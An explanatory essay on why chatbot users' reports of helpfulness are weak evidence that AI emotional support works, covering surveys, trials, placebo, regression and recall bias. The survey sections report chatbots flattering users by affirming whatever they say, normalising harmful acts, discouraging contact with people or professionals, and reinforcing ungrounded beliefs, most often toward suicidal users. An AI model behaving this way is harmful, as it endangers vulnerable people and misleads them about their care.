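# Why users' own reports of helpfulness are weak evidence about AI emotional support

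## What a report of helpfulness measures

AI emotional support is the use of a conversational AI system for comfort, company, coping advice or help with a mental health problem. Nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have turned to it for this kind of help, as have almost half of users in severe psychological distress (Gawel, *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, 2026).

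In *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI*, Hudon, Bhat and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of product: general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which will discuss almost anything; companion apps such as Replika, which offer a lasting relationship with an artificial character; and purpose-built mental health chatbots such as Woebot and Wysa, which deliver structured exercises, many from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a talking treatment that works on habits of thought and action. They warn against assuming that evidence about one kind applies to another. The warning is reasonable because Woebot and Wysa began mainly as rule-based programs that followed decision trees. According to *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, the makers of general-purpose assistants did not create them for mental health support,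 and nobody has adequately validated them for it.

Most people who use chatbots for emotional support say that it helps. In one survey, reported in slides on the US Food and Drug Administration's website, 82.3% of users gave high ratings for overall helpfulness. These answers may be sincere, but they are weak evidence that the chatbot helped, because many of the same people would probably have given the same answer even if it hadn't.

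### Five ways to record how it went

Suppose a woman with low mood talks to a chatbot most evenings for a month. Someone who wants to know how it went could collect any of these:

- Her judgement that the chatbot helped her, given as a survey answer, a review or a thumbs-up. This is a helpfulness report.
- Her mood just after a chat, say on a scale from 0 to 10.
- Her score on a symptom scale. On the PHQ-9, which Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams introduced in *The PHQ-9* (2001), patients mark how often nine symptoms of depression have bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), for a total between 0 and 27. The GAD-7 works the same way for anxiety, with seven items.
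- A rating by a clinician who interviews her without knowing whether she used the chatbot or belonged to a comparison group. Researchers call such a clinician masked, or blinded.
- Behaviour or records: days at work, visits to a clinic, a hospital admission.

These can come apart. An evening's chat can lift her mood until bedtime and leave the month's PHQ-9 score where it was.

Sewerynek, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Item Patient-Rated Helpfulness and Improvement as an Alternative to Standardized Questionnaires*, measured how closely reports of helpfulness agree with symptom scales. Their 135 participants, young adults and mostly women, had received CBT by instant messaging from human therapists through the provider ieso. Roughly a month after the last session, they answered yes or no to the question "Did you find your sessions with ieso helpful?" The correlation between a "yes"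 and improvement was 0.20 on the PHQ-9, 0.30 on the GAD-7 and 0.28 on a questionnaire about daily functioning (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Answers to another question, about how much symptoms and functioning had improved, correlated more strongly with the scales, at 0.42 to 0.45. When both answers were in one statistical model, the helpfulness answer no longer added anything significant.

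Part of that gap may come from the format, since a yes/no item has less room to vary than one with five options. Sewerynek and colleagues could not separate the effect of format from that of content. They are more favorable to single questions than the correlations might suggest, and think the improvement item, and to a lesser extent the helpfulness item, may be useful in very large studies where repeated questionnaires are impractical.

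### "It helped me" is a claim about cause

A user who says a chatbot helped is claiming to be better off than they would have been without it. Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2021), in *Are Participants Good Evaluators?*, emphasize that this differs from ordinary customer satisfaction. Users can tell whether they liked a chatbot, but to judge whether it helped, they have to compare the month they had with how it would have gone otherwise, which they never see. Low mood often lifts without help, and people tend to look for help when they feel worst, so many would have improved anyway.

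Smith and colleagues tested how well people judge what a programme did for them. They used data from three US employment and welfare programmes that had run randomized experiments and also asked participants to evaluate the programme. From the experiments, they estimated how much each programme had helped different kinds of participants, then checked whether those who had gained more were more likely to say it had helped. They found essentially no relationship in two programmes and a modest one in the third, mainly among older participants. They suspect that a better-worded question explains the third result.

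Participants' answers did follow a pattern, however. In *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?*, a companion paper on one of the programmes, Smith, Whalley and Wilcox found that evaluations tracked how intensive the service had been, how well people were doing afterwards, and how much their situation had changed. These are sensible things to go by when people have only their own lives to look at. This literature is tiny, and finding a job is very different from feeling less depressed, so the result shows how people can misjudge whether a programme helped them but is weak evidence of how often chatbot users do.

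Even the before-and-after comparison depends on remembering the "before". *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change* gives the example of an imagined patient six months after a prostate operation. He rates his health today at five out of ten and recalls it as nine before the operation, but his doctor's file shows that he said three at the time. His recorded ratings have risen by two points, although from memory he would report a drop of four. This kind of error more often makes treatment look better. *Patient reports of the outcomes of treatment*, a review of 79 papers by Lloyd, Jenkinson and colleagues (2014), notes that retrospective questions have given more favourable results than monitoring the same patients over time.

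Lloyd and colleagues nonetheless favour asking patients directly whether treatment improved their health, because such questions produce less lopsidedly positive answers than questions about satisfaction and sometimes pick up changes that functional scales miss. But much of their evidence comes from physical treatments such as hip replacement. A patient with a worn-out hip has a fair idea of how it would have felt without surgery, but it is much harder for someone who was miserable in January to judge how she would have felt in February without support.

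### How a trial supplies the missing comparison

Researchers can't observe the same person over the same month both with and without a chatbot, so they compare different people. In a randomized trial, a computer might randomly assign 100 of 200 volunteers to use a chatbot and the other 100, the control group, to go without it. This is a waiting-list control if the second group gets nothing for now but is promised the chatbot later, and an active control if they spend a similar amount of time on a workbook.

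The effect size is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their average. For example, if both groups average 15 on the PHQ-9 at the start, and a month later the chatbot group averages 9 and the control group 12, the difference is 3. With a standard deviation of 6, the effect size is 3 divided by 6, or 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

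In this invented trial, the average chatbot user's score falls by six points, but it would have fallen by three without the chatbot. She cannot tell from her own experience how much of the drop the chatbot caused.

### Symptom scales are self-report too

The PHQ-9 is also self-reported, so it seems odd to trust a patient's answer about her sleep but distrust her when she says "it helped."

Reporting symptoms is a different task from judging what caused them to change. On the PHQ-9, a user reports how often she has felt down or slept badly in the past two weeks, and she doesn't have to explain why. The comparison between randomized groups addresses the cause, and it also removes any error that both groups make alike. If everyone in the trial above understates their symptoms by two points, the averages become 7 and 10, and the difference is still 3.

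Without a control group, a symptom scale loses most of its advantage over users' own reports. In *How much change is enough?*, a study of depression in UK primary care, scores on the PHQ-9, another depression scale and the GAD-7 fell even among patients who said they felt "the same". So a fall in chatbot users' PHQ-9 scores, without a comparison group, is not much better evidence of an effect than their own reports.

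Randomization cannot remove error that differs between the groups, and people in a chatbot trial usually know which group they are in. Miguel, Harrer and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reports vs clinician ratings of efficacies of psychotherapies for depression*, distinguish two effects of knowing this. Hope in the treated group and disappointment in the control group can change how people feel. Knowing the group can also change people's answers without changing how they feel, as when someone who wants the treatment to succeed rates her symptoms slightly lower than they are. Both problems affect symptom scales as well as helpfulness reports.

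Miguel and colleagues also tested how much this matters, using 91 randomized trials of psychotherapy for depression, with 7,250 participants, that included both self-report scales and clinicians' ratings. The self-report scales showed slightly smaller effects than the clinicians' ratings (0.75 against 0.87), when they should have shown larger ones if patients were exaggerating the benefits of treatment. The gap was 0.10 in the same direction when the comparison was limited to masked clinicians, and it disappeared in trials of adults in general. They rate the certainty of this evidence as low, the trials concerned psychotherapy rather than chatbots, and masked clinicians still depend heavily on what patients tell them. Still, the finding suggests that self-report itself is not the problem, since patients can describe their symptoms accurately while only guessing at the cause.

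Symptom scales also have flaws. Some patients in *Process evaluation of a stepped-care program to prevent depression in primary care* felt that their PHQ-9 scores did not match how their mood had changed over the year, and most of the practice nurses agreed. One patient, when told that her score was better, said that "it did not feel like it had improved".

### How weak is "weak"?

The strength of a piece of evidence depends on how much likelier it is if a claim is true than if the claim is false. For a helpfulness report the likelihood ratio is

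P(report | works) / P(report | does not work)

that is, the probability that a user says "it helped" when the chatbot has left her better off than she would otherwise have been, divided by the probability that she says so when it has not. A ratio of 1 means that the report carries no information. Evidence is weak when the ratio is close to 1.

In an invented example, 90% of users would say "it helped" when the chatbot works, and 80% would say so when it does not. One sincere endorsement then multiplies the odds that the chatbot works by 0.90 / 0.80 = 1.125. Someone who began at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, would end at odds of 1.125 to 1, which is about 53% (1.125 / 2.125). A complaint would change her estimate more. Since 10% of users would say "it did not help" when the chatbot works and 20% when it does not, a complaint multiplies the odds by 0.5 and lowers her estimate from 50% to about 33%.

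The PHQ-9, when used as intended to detect depression, offers a comparison. Kroenke and colleagues checked the scores of 580 patients against interviews by mental health professionals who had not seen the scores. A score of 10 or more was 7.1 times as likely in a patient with major depression as in one without. Such a score would raise the same 50% starting probability to about 88%, though this is the probability that someone is depressed, not that anything has helped them.

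Sewerynek and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate from real patients. According to the scales, 52% of their sample recovered and 48% did not. Those who recovered and called the sessions helpful made up 46% of the sample, and those who called them helpful without having recovered made up another 27%. So about 88% of the recovered patients said "yes", compared with about 56% of the rest. That is a ratio of roughly 1.6, which means a "yes" would raise a starting probability of 50% to about 61%. This is stronger evidence than in the invented case, but still modest. The estimate probably overstates how much a "yes" shows about the therapy, because some patients would have recovered without it, and they are likely to say "yes" too.

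Collecting thousands of reports gives a more precise estimate of the share of chatbot users who say "it helped", but it doesn't show what share would say so about a useless product. If we knew that 90% of users say "it helped" when a product works and 80% say it when the product doesn't, a large survey in which 90% said so would come close to settling whether the chatbot works. But the 80% figure has to come from people who used something that doesn't work, and a survey of the chatbot's users has no such group.

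None of this is evidence against chatbots. A ratio near 1 should barely change a reader's view of whether a particular chatbot works, and if she already had good reasons to think it does, she still has them.

### What users know best

Users are the best source on how they feel now, whether they felt heard, and whether they want to continue. A control group would not improve on their answers to these questions. Patients may also care about different outcomes from the ones professionals record. Lloyd and colleagues cite research in which patients' satisfaction with surgery matched clinicians' ratings poorly, and they interpret this as a difference over which outcomes matter. If a lonely man wants someone to talk to at two in the morning and says the chatbot gave him that, his answer settles whether he got it. But he can only guess whether he is less depressed by spring than he would have been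 without those conversations.

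## What surveys and satisfaction scores show

In US surveys, about nine in ten young people who have asked a chatbot for mental health advice say it was helpful. In a large English survey, only a little over half do. Part of the gap probably comes from differences in the answer options.

The best-known US figure is that 92.7% of young people who had sought advice from generative AI when feeling sad, angry or nervous found it somewhat or very helpful. It comes from *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 1,058 people aged 12 to 21 in February and March 2025. An estimated 13.1% had ever sought such "advice or help", and both percentages are weighted to match the US population. Only 112 people rated the advice, of whom 31 chose "very helpful", 73 "somewhat helpful" and 8 "not helpful".

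The group repeated the survey in November 2025, with slightly different wording and 1,009 respondents. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) found that use had risen to 19.2%, while the share who called the advice helpful was almost unchanged at 91.7%. Most of the approval was again mild, with 66.7% answering "somewhat helpful" and 25.0% "very helpful". They caution that the ratings may reflect the chatbots' tendency to affirm whatever users say (sycophancy) rather than good advice.

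Both surveys offered two favourable answers, one unfavourable answer and no neutral one. A teenager who thought the advice was pleasant but made no difference had to choose between "somewhat helpful" and "not helpful", and "somewhat helpful" is easier to say.

*General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents* (Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of English schools and colleges that did offer a neutral answer. In the survey, 662 students had used AI for mental health support in the past year. Of the 580 who rated it, 55.9% chose "helpful", 31.4% "neither helpful nor unhelpful" and 12.8% "unhelpful". If everyone in the neutral group had said "somewhat helpful", approval would have reached 87%, close to the US figures. But the surveys also differ in country and framing. The English questionnaire asked where students had found mental health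 support and listed AI among many sources, whereas the US surveys asked about AI from the start. So the neutral option may explain only some of the difference.

Of the 662 English students, 92.1% had also used some other kind of support, and nearly half had used health or social care services. Some may therefore have credited AI with help that came from a counsellor or a friend.

### Similar ratings, different harms

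Helpfulness ratings can also be similar for users who are coping and users in serious trouble. In the English survey, students were more likely to want additional support if they had self-harmed, were often lonely or had more symptoms of depression and anxiety. None of these factors was significantly associated with whether they called AI helpful.

Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, found a similar pattern with much more detailed questions. They surveyed 202 US adults who had recent mental health concerns and had used a chatbot for emotional support in the past year. About half had also had suicidal thoughts during that year. The researchers based their questions on Reddit posts about using AI in distress. Participants rated how much eight goals mattered to them and how often AI had helped with each. They also reported which of fifteen AI behaviours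 they had encountered and what happened after their conversations.

Most participants (74.8%) said their interactions were helpful or relieving often or very often, and only 3.0% said they were harmful or destabilizing that often. Yet 54.0% had experienced at least one of three behaviours that Varadarajan and colleagues class as facilitating harm: encouraging or normalizing something harmful, discouraging the user from talking to other people or professionals, and reinforcing an ungrounded belief. The share was 44.1% among participants without active suicidal thoughts, 66.7% among those with them, and 90.5% among the 21 people who had spent time in a psychiatric hospital that year.

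Participants with and without suicidal thoughts did not differ significantly on any measure of benefit. But the suicidal group reported more harm-facilitating behaviour (effect size 0.57), more reliance on AI (0.47) and more harmful or destabilizing experiences (0.42). A company that collected only helpfulness ratings from these people would not have seen that one group was faring worse.

Participants also rated how important various goals were to them and how often AI helped with each. The gap between the two ratings was largest for staying safe from suicidal or self-harm urges. Of the 107 participants who rated this goal very or extremely important, 65 (61%) said that AI helped often or almost every time. There was almost no gap for practical problem-solving.

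These answers are users' own accounts of a whole year, and the researchers did not check them against chat logs. A person who got one bad response in a year of useful ones was not necessarily harmed. People in greater distress may also have different conversations, or read the same reply differently. The survey therefore cannot show that chatbots made anyone more suicidal, but it does show that the same person often reported both that a chatbot helped and that it encouraged something harmful.

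### People who do not answer

A survey of a product's current users misses everyone who has quit. Even a survey of the general population can miss people who are too unwell to answer or do not want to describe a bad experience, and it always misses people who have died.

Suppose 1,000 people start using a chatbot and 300 are still using it a month later. The company surveys those 300, and 270 of them, or 90%, say it helped. If 30% of the 700 who left would have said the same, that adds 210 people. The approval rate among everyone who started is then

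(270 + 210) / 1,000 = 48%.

The company can't tell how far off its 90% is without asking the people who left. If none of them felt helped, the true rate is 27%, and if all of them did, it is 97%. Leaving doesn't necessarily mean the AI failed to help, since some people leave because they feel better.

Satisfaction scores can rise because dissatisfied users leave. Suppose 1,000 people start using a chatbot and 300 remain after a month, 270 of them satisfied, for an approval rate of 90%. If 20 of the 30 unhappy users leave in the second month and everyone else stays, approval rises to 96% (270 out of 280), although the chatbot has helped nobody new. Surveys can understate harm for the same reason. If the chatbot makes 50 of the original 1,000 users worse and 45 of them leave in the first month, the harmed users make up 5% of those who started but under 2% of those the company surveys at the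 end of that month.

The youth surveys are less exposed to this problem, because McBain and colleagues asked about ever having used AI and Okechukwu and colleagues asked about the past year. Someone who tried a chatbot once and hated it could say so. Their weakness is that many people didn't answer. About half of those invited to the first US survey and about four in ten of those invited to the second did not respond. In England, 82 of the 662 AI users gave no helpfulness rating. If they were included, the share answering "helpful" would be 49% if none of them felt helped and 61% if all of them did.

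### The students who said Replika saved them

The most cited survey of this kind, *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024), is now mainly of historical interest because its data date from late 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. The researchers emailed people chosen at random from a list of Replika users, and 1,006 students took part. Participants had to be adults who had used the app for more than a month, so the survey excluded anyone who had tried it and quickly given up.

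The students completed standard scales of loneliness and social support and answered open questions about their lives, their beliefs about Replika and what using it had done for them. Thirty of them, or 3%, wrote unprompted that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. One said that Replika was "almost certainly" the only reason, at least once, that they had not taken their own life.

Because these remarks were unprompted, the 3% is not a success rate. To calculate one, the researchers would have needed to know how many of the 1,006 had been close to attempting suicide, and how many of those had found Replika unhelpful or harmful. More than thirty users might credit the app, since others may have had the same experience and not mentioned it. Maples and colleagues say that selection bias is one reason to study the positive findings further before drawing conclusions.

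That caution can get lost when others cite the result. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* discusses it under the heading of real-world deployment and "population-level reach", as a finding that 3% of Replika users "reported halted suicidal ideation". The thirty users who reported this were students who had kept using the app, and we don't know what most of them would have done without it.

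Critics on the website The Luddite objected that the participants had selected themselves by choosing Replika, and that many may have chosen it for its romantic or sexual features, which the critics said the researchers had not described properly. 404 Media reported that Maples was also chief executive of an educational AI company. Neither point shows that the thirty students were wrong, but the first is a good reason not to expect the same result from other people or other chatbots. The bigger problem is that the study had no comparison group.

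### Satisfaction with human therapists

Researchers have measured both satisfaction and symptoms in human psychotherapy, which offers a check on how much satisfaction can reveal. Among ieso's clients, who received therapy by message, satisfaction and symptoms were only weakly related, with a correlation of 0.30 at most. *Clinical Outcome, Consumer Satisfaction, and Ad Hoc Ratings of Improvement in Children's Mental Health* (Lambert, Salzer and Bickman, 1998) found little relation in children's services between satisfaction and the change in symptoms from before to after treatment.

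If satisfaction and improvement both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.30 means that the more satisfied of two randomly chosen clients will also be the more improved one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That correlation is too weak for satisfaction ratings to replace a symptom scale.

In the 1990s, psychologists argued about a much larger survey of therapy clients. *Consumer Reports*, a US magazine best known for testing products, added questions about mental health to a questionnaire sent to 180,000 subscribers in 1994. About 22,000 replied. Some 7,000 answered the mental health questions, and 2,900 of these had seen a mental health professional. The results, published in November 1995, were very favourable. Among people who had felt "very poor" when they began treatment, 87% now felt at least "so-so". Those who had stayed in therapy longer reported more improvement,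 and no type of therapy did better than the others. The magazine's overall score combined people's satisfaction, how much they thought treatment had helped, and how their general emotional state had changed.

Martin Seligman, a psychologist who had advised the magazine, defended the survey in *The Effectiveness of Psychotherapy* (1995). He argued that randomized trials study an artificial kind of therapy, in which therapists typically follow a manual for a fixed number of sessions and patients are selected for a single disorder. Ordinary clients choose their therapist, often have several problems, and continue until they improve or give up, while the therapist changes approach if something isn't working. Seligman thought trials could therefore underestimate what therapy achieves in practice. He acknowledged that the survey had no proper control group and may have over-represented successes,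 especially among members of Alcoholics Anonymous, because people who had dropped out were less likely to be counted. As a partial substitute for a control group, he compared groups within the survey, such as people who had short and long treatment.

Those comparisons can't show that longer therapy helps more. Clients who are improving have more reason to stay than those who are not, so long-term clients could report better results even if the extra months did nothing. Neil Jacobson and Andrew Christensen replied in *Studying the Effectiveness of Psychotherapy* (1996) that the survey could not show that therapy worked because of its design. They thought better clinical trials, such as ones that admitted more typical patients, could answer Seligman's questions about ordinary practice.

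The critics were right about cause, because readers who had received a useless treatment might have sent in much the same answers. The magazine's readers were probably right, on average, that therapy helped, since randomized trials find that psychotherapy reduces depression. Seligman was also right that trials can leave out much of what happens in practice, and that someone should study what they leave out.

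### What surveys find that trials miss

Surveys are much better at showing who turns to chatbots, and why, than at showing whether chatbots help. *The Jerusalem Post*'s *Israelis in emotional distress are turning to ChatGPT for help, study finds* describes a survey by Dorit Hadar Shoval and Elad Refoua of 584 Israeli adults who had used generative AI in the past year. Almost half of those in severe distress sought support from AI, but that group included only 66 people. NEWSru.co.il's *Каждый третий пользователь обращается к ИИ за психологической помощью. Израильское исследование* (2026) notes that the survey counted a single conversation the same as regular use and did not assess whether the chatbot had helped or harmed. The survey is still useful evidence that many distressed people are looking for something they lack elsewhere.

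A shortage of human help may be only part of the reason people turn to AI for emotional support. *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider*, a policy brief, links the use of chatbots to long waiting times in the United Kingdom and to the cost of therapy in China. But most of the people whom Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed were already in therapy or taking psychiatric medication. Their most common reason for turning to AI, chosen by 62.4%, was not wanting to burden or worry another person. Only 30.7% said that they could not afford professional support. The questionnaire listed more interpersonal reasons than practical ones, which may have widened the gap, but cheaper therapy alone would not help someone who is afraid of being a burden. One participant feared that a hospital admission would leave nobody to look after their husband, who had Alzheimer's.

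Surveys also show that many people who use chatbots this way don't tell those who might notice a problem. In the second US survey, 63.3% of young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* surveyed first-year psychology students. Of the 42 who had used chatbots this way and had been in treatment at some point, 35 had not told their therapist, who then couldn't ask what the chatbot had advised.

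Users can also report harms that researchers would not have thought to measure. Varadarajan and colleagues found that 81.2% of participants had received generic or repetitive replies, and those who received them more often also reported more bad outcomes after their conversations (a correlation of 0.37). One participant said they felt worse because ChatGPT often forgot what it had been told. A trial might record this as a technical fault or not record it at all. Participants whose chatbot had suggested contacting a friend, relative or peer had about twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted, whereas suggestions to seek professional or crisis support had no detectable association with contacting anyone. A future trial could test these findings.

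## Why people can feel helped when the help did not work

In research on other kinds of help, some treatments that failed in randomized trials were popular with the people who received them. A survey of chatbot users can't show how many of them would also have praised a product that did nothing.

Lilienfeld, Ritschel and colleagues (2014), in *Why Ineffective Psychotherapies Appear to Work*, list 26 reasons, in three groups, why clients, therapists and researchers can believe that an ineffective treatment works. In the first group, the client only seems to have changed. In the second, the client has improved, but for reasons outside the treatment, such as a new job or the passing of time. In the third, the improvement comes from something almost any credible treatment offers, such as hope, rather than from the method itself. A chatbot user could make any of these mistakes while answering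 honestly.

### Natural recovery

Depression often lifts without treatment. *Remission in Depression and Associated Factors at Different Assessment Times* cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of others) in which about a quarter of people with undiagnosed depression were in remission within three months, a third within six months and half within a year. *One-year recovery rates for young people with depression and/or anxiety*, another meta-analysis, found that 54% of young people with symptoms recovered within a year without any specific mental health treatment.

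Suppose 1,000 people with depression start using a chatbot that has no effect. If they recover at the rate in the first meta-analysis, about 250 of them will be well three months later, having talked to the chatbot throughout. Many of them would probably give it some credit.

According to *Empirical evidence for definitions of episode, remission, recovery, relapse and recurrence*, a meta-analysis by Whiteford and colleagues found that the rate of spontaneous remission falls over time, although they had little data on the first weeks. So a woman who turns to a chatbot soon after her mood drops is using it when she is most likely to recover anyway. Someone who has been depressed for three years and recovers a month after starting to use a chatbot has stronger evidence that it helped, but not proof.

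*Testing the Analytical Rumination Hypothesis* cites an estimate that natural recovery accounts for only 20% to 35% of the improvement in clinical trials.

### Regression to the mean

People tend to look for help when they feel unusually bad, and an unusually bad score is likely to be followed by a less extreme one.

Suppose that scores on a symptom scale average 6 in the population, with a standard deviation of 5, and that people's scores on two occasions a month apart have a correlation of 0.7. For people who sign up for a chatbot when they score 16, the expected score a month later, with no treatment, is

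6 + 0.7 × (16 − 6) = 13.

The people who signed up started ten points above the average, and on average they lose three of those points. This happens because a score of 16 usually reflects both a person's normal level and some passing bad luck, such as a quarrel or a run of poor sleep. By next month the bad luck will probably have passed, while the person's normal level will be the same. People with the same normal level who were having a good week scored lower and didn't sign up.

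Three points is only the average change. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 80% of the people who signed up at 16 will score lower the next time, and nearly 30% will score at least five points lower, a drop doctors often treat as a meaningful improvement on the PHQ-9. A useless chatbot would therefore have many users who felt better and whose lower scores seemed to confirm it.

The same formula predicts that people who start at 15 will fall to 12.3. In the invented trial described earlier, the group without a chatbot fell from 15 to 12, so regression alone could explain nearly all of that drop.

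How far people regress depends on which average they are regressing towards. Patients with long-standing depression might average 15, so one who signs up at 16 would be expected to score 15.7 next time. Regression is therefore a good explanation for improvement in people having a bad month, but a poor one in people who have been ill for years. It also overlaps with natural recovery, since the correlation is below 1 partly because some people's depression lifts between the two tests. Adding a separate allowance for natural recovery to the three points would count some of the same improvement twice.

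### Placebo effects

Asthma shows the placebo effect unusually clearly because researchers can measure patients' breathing as well as ask about it. In *Active Albuterol or Placebo, Sham Acupuncture, or No Intervention in Asthma*, Wechsler, Kelley and colleagues (2011) studied 39 patients under four conditions on different visits: an inhaler with a drug that opens the airways, a placebo inhaler, fake acupuncture, and no treatment. The drug increased the amount of air patients could breathe out in one second by 20%, compared with about 7% in each of the other conditions. But the patients rated their own improvement at 50% with the drug, 45% with the placebo inhaler, 46% with fake acupuncture, and 21% with no treatment.

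The patients rated all three treatments above no treatment, but they rated the real drug and the fakes about the same. Someone who had only their ratings would have concluded that all three treatments worked about equally well.

Depression has no equivalent of the breathing test. If a woman expects a chatbot to help, and as a result feels less hopeless and sleeps better, she is less depressed. But her improvement doesn't show that the chatbot's advice was good, and a workbook or a different chatbot might have helped her as much. Later experiments on AI test the effect of expectations by changing what people expect from it.

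Counting everyone who improves on a placebo overestimates the placebo effect. Macmillan's *Treatment Effectiveness*, a textbook chapter, describes research in which people with mild or moderate depression did as well on a placebo as on an antidepressant, while people with severe depression did much better on the drug. Some of those who improved on the placebo would have recovered without it. To isolate the placebo effect, researchers have to compare a placebo with no treatment. Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche (2010) reviewed trials that did this in *Placebo Interventions for All Clinical Conditions* and found a small average effect on outcomes that patients reported themselves. They could not rule out that some of it came from patients giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

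### Demand effects

People speak more favorably of a product when they think its maker is asking. *"Yours is Better!"* (Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2012) reports on 450 interviews in Bangalore in which people compared two pieces of technology. When the two were identical, people were about two and a half times as likely to prefer the one they believed the interviewer had developed. When the interviewer was a foreigner who needed a translator, they were about five times as likely to prefer it. Some preferred the interviewer's version even when the researchers had made it obviously worse.

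People can give polite ratings even when a computer is asking. In *Are People Polite to Computers?* (1999), Nass, Moon and Carney had people work with a computer and then evaluate it. Those who answered questions on the same computer rated it better than those who answered on a different computer or on paper. Computers in the 1990s had little personality. A chatbot that has been warm to someone for an hour before asking "Was this helpful?" may get an even more polite answer, although the experiment can't show how much more.

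Demand effects are a weaker explanation for the answers in the anonymous surveys of young people described earlier, since McBain and colleagues were not selling a chatbot. They matter more for ratings that a company collects inside its own app.

### Justification of effort

People who have worked hard for something have a motive to believe it was worth the trouble. For *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group* (1959), Aronson and Mills invited college women to join a discussion group about sex. To get in, some had to read embarrassing sexual material aloud to the experimenter, while others had an easier test or none. All of them then heard the same recording of the group, which Aronson and Mills had made as dull as they could. The women who had taken the most embarrassing test liked the group best.

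Effort can also produce real change. In *Cognitive Dissonance and Psychotherapy*, Axsom and Cooper (1985) gave overweight women mental tasks unrelated to weight loss. Women who did a demanding version lost more weight than those who did an easy one, and the difference was still there six months later. Axsom and Cooper proposed that the women justified their effort by caring more about losing weight. Participants who said the programme helped would have been right, even if they misunderstood why.

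This mechanism probably matters less for chatbots than for human therapy. Typing a few messages takes little effort and is often free, so users have little to justify. It could matter more for someone who pays for a companion app or has spent a year telling it things nobody else knows.

### Misremembering the past

People can also believe they have improved because they remember their past as worse than it was. Conway and Ross tested this in *Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had* (1984) with a study-skills course, which they chose because earlier research suggested that such courses achieve little, even though students expect them to work.

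Students who wanted to take the course first rated their study skills. Conway and Ross then randomly assigned them either to take it straight away or to join a waiting list. After the course, both groups tried to recall their initial ratings.

The students who had taken the course remembered their original ratings as lower than they really were, while the students on the waiting list made no consistent error in either direction. The students who took the course also reported more improvement than the waiting list did and expected better exam results, but their grades were no better. About six months later, they remembered their grades from that term as higher than they had been, and the waiting list again showed no such bias.

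Conway and Ross argue that people use their beliefs about change to reconstruct what they can't remember well. A student who has just finished a course assumes she has improved. If her skills now seem about average, she infers that they used to be poor.

Some findings of this kind may arise because a course teaches students how much there is to know, so they correctly realize that they had overrated themselves. But Conway and Ross asked students to recall a particular rating, not to reassess their old skills, so remembering a lower number than they had given was an error even if their standards had changed.

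Surgical patients show a similar bias. In *A comparison of conventional and retrospective measures of change in symptoms*, people who had undergone a hernia repair or had their gallbladder removed remembered more improvement than their answers from before and after surgery showed. Both operations relieve symptoms, so these patients overestimated a real benefit.

People sometimes make the opposite error. In *Quality Assessment and Modulating Factors on Self-Regulatory Behavior in Peer-Assisted Medical Learning*, 335 people on technical medical courses rated their skills before the course, then rated those earlier skills again afterwards. The two ratings differed significantly for 23 of the 35 skills, and for 22 of those 23 the later rating was higher. Relying on the later ratings would have made the courses look less useful. So a chatbot user who recalls a terrible January may be exaggerating,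 but nobody can know without a record of what she said in January.

### Relief without recovery

Talking to someone sympathetic can make a person feel better without making the event itself less upsetting. Most people believe that talking about an emotion helps get rid of it. Zech and Rimé (2005), in *Is talking about an emotional experience helpful?*, reported two experiments in which some participants talked about a bad experience and others described the facts, talked about something trivial or did not talk at all. Talking about the experience did not speed up emotional recovery, but participants who did so reported more benefit from the session than the control groups did.

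Nils and Rimé (2012), in *Beyond the Myth of Venting*, tried to find out what kind of conversation leads to recovery. They showed 89 young adults a nine-and-a-half-minute film about Nazi concentration camps, cruelty to animals and girls forced into prostitution. Each viewer then talked about the film for five to ten minutes with a close friend, partner or sibling. The researchers had told these listeners how to respond, without the viewers' knowledge.

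Some listeners were told to comfort the viewer by listening with empathy and sympathy, and others were told to stay emotionally neutral. Half the listeners in each group also encouraged the viewer to think about the film differently, for instance by saying that the cattle markets it showed had closed because of the footage, and that people also develop vaccines and help the homeless. The other half offered no opinions. Two days later, 81 of the viewers came back, watched the film again and rated how much it upset them and how much the conversation had benefited them.

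| What the listener had done | How upsetting the film was two days later (1 to 10) | Benefit of the conversation (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Comforted and encouraged rethinking | 6.09 | 4.62 |
| Comforted only | 7.15 | 4.47 |
| Encouraged rethinking only | 5.30 | 4.23 |
| Neither | 7.02 | 3.70 |

The viewers who had received only comfort were the most upset by the second showing, and those whose listeners had only encouraged them to rethink were the least upset. Yet the comforted group rated the conversation slightly higher.

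Averaged over both styles of listening, viewers prompted to rethink were clearly less upset at the second showing than the rest (5.70 against 7.08). Comfort had no lasting effect on distress, and immediately after the conversation the comforted viewers were more upset than the others (7.01 against 6.23). But they felt closer to their listener and less lonely, though neither difference was detectable two days later.

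The evidence about ratings is weaker. Viewers who had been comforted rated the benefit at 4.51 on average and the others at 3.96, a difference that fell short of statistical significance. Rethinking had no significant effect on ratings, although it alone had reduced distress. With about 20 people in each of the four groups, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. It provides better evidence that ratings can fail to track recovery than that comfort reliably raises ratings.

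Nils and Rimé suspect that people mistake the relief of being listened to for recovery. The benefit score combined statements that the conversation had made the viewer feel better, given them a different perspective and reduced their negative feelings. Going by the other measures, comfort had not produced the last two. An earlier experiment by Lepore and colleagues, which Nils and Rimé describe, also fits their account. People who talked about an upsetting film to someone who challenged their view of it recovered better than people who did not talk, but those who talked to a supportive listener recovered no better than people who did not talk.

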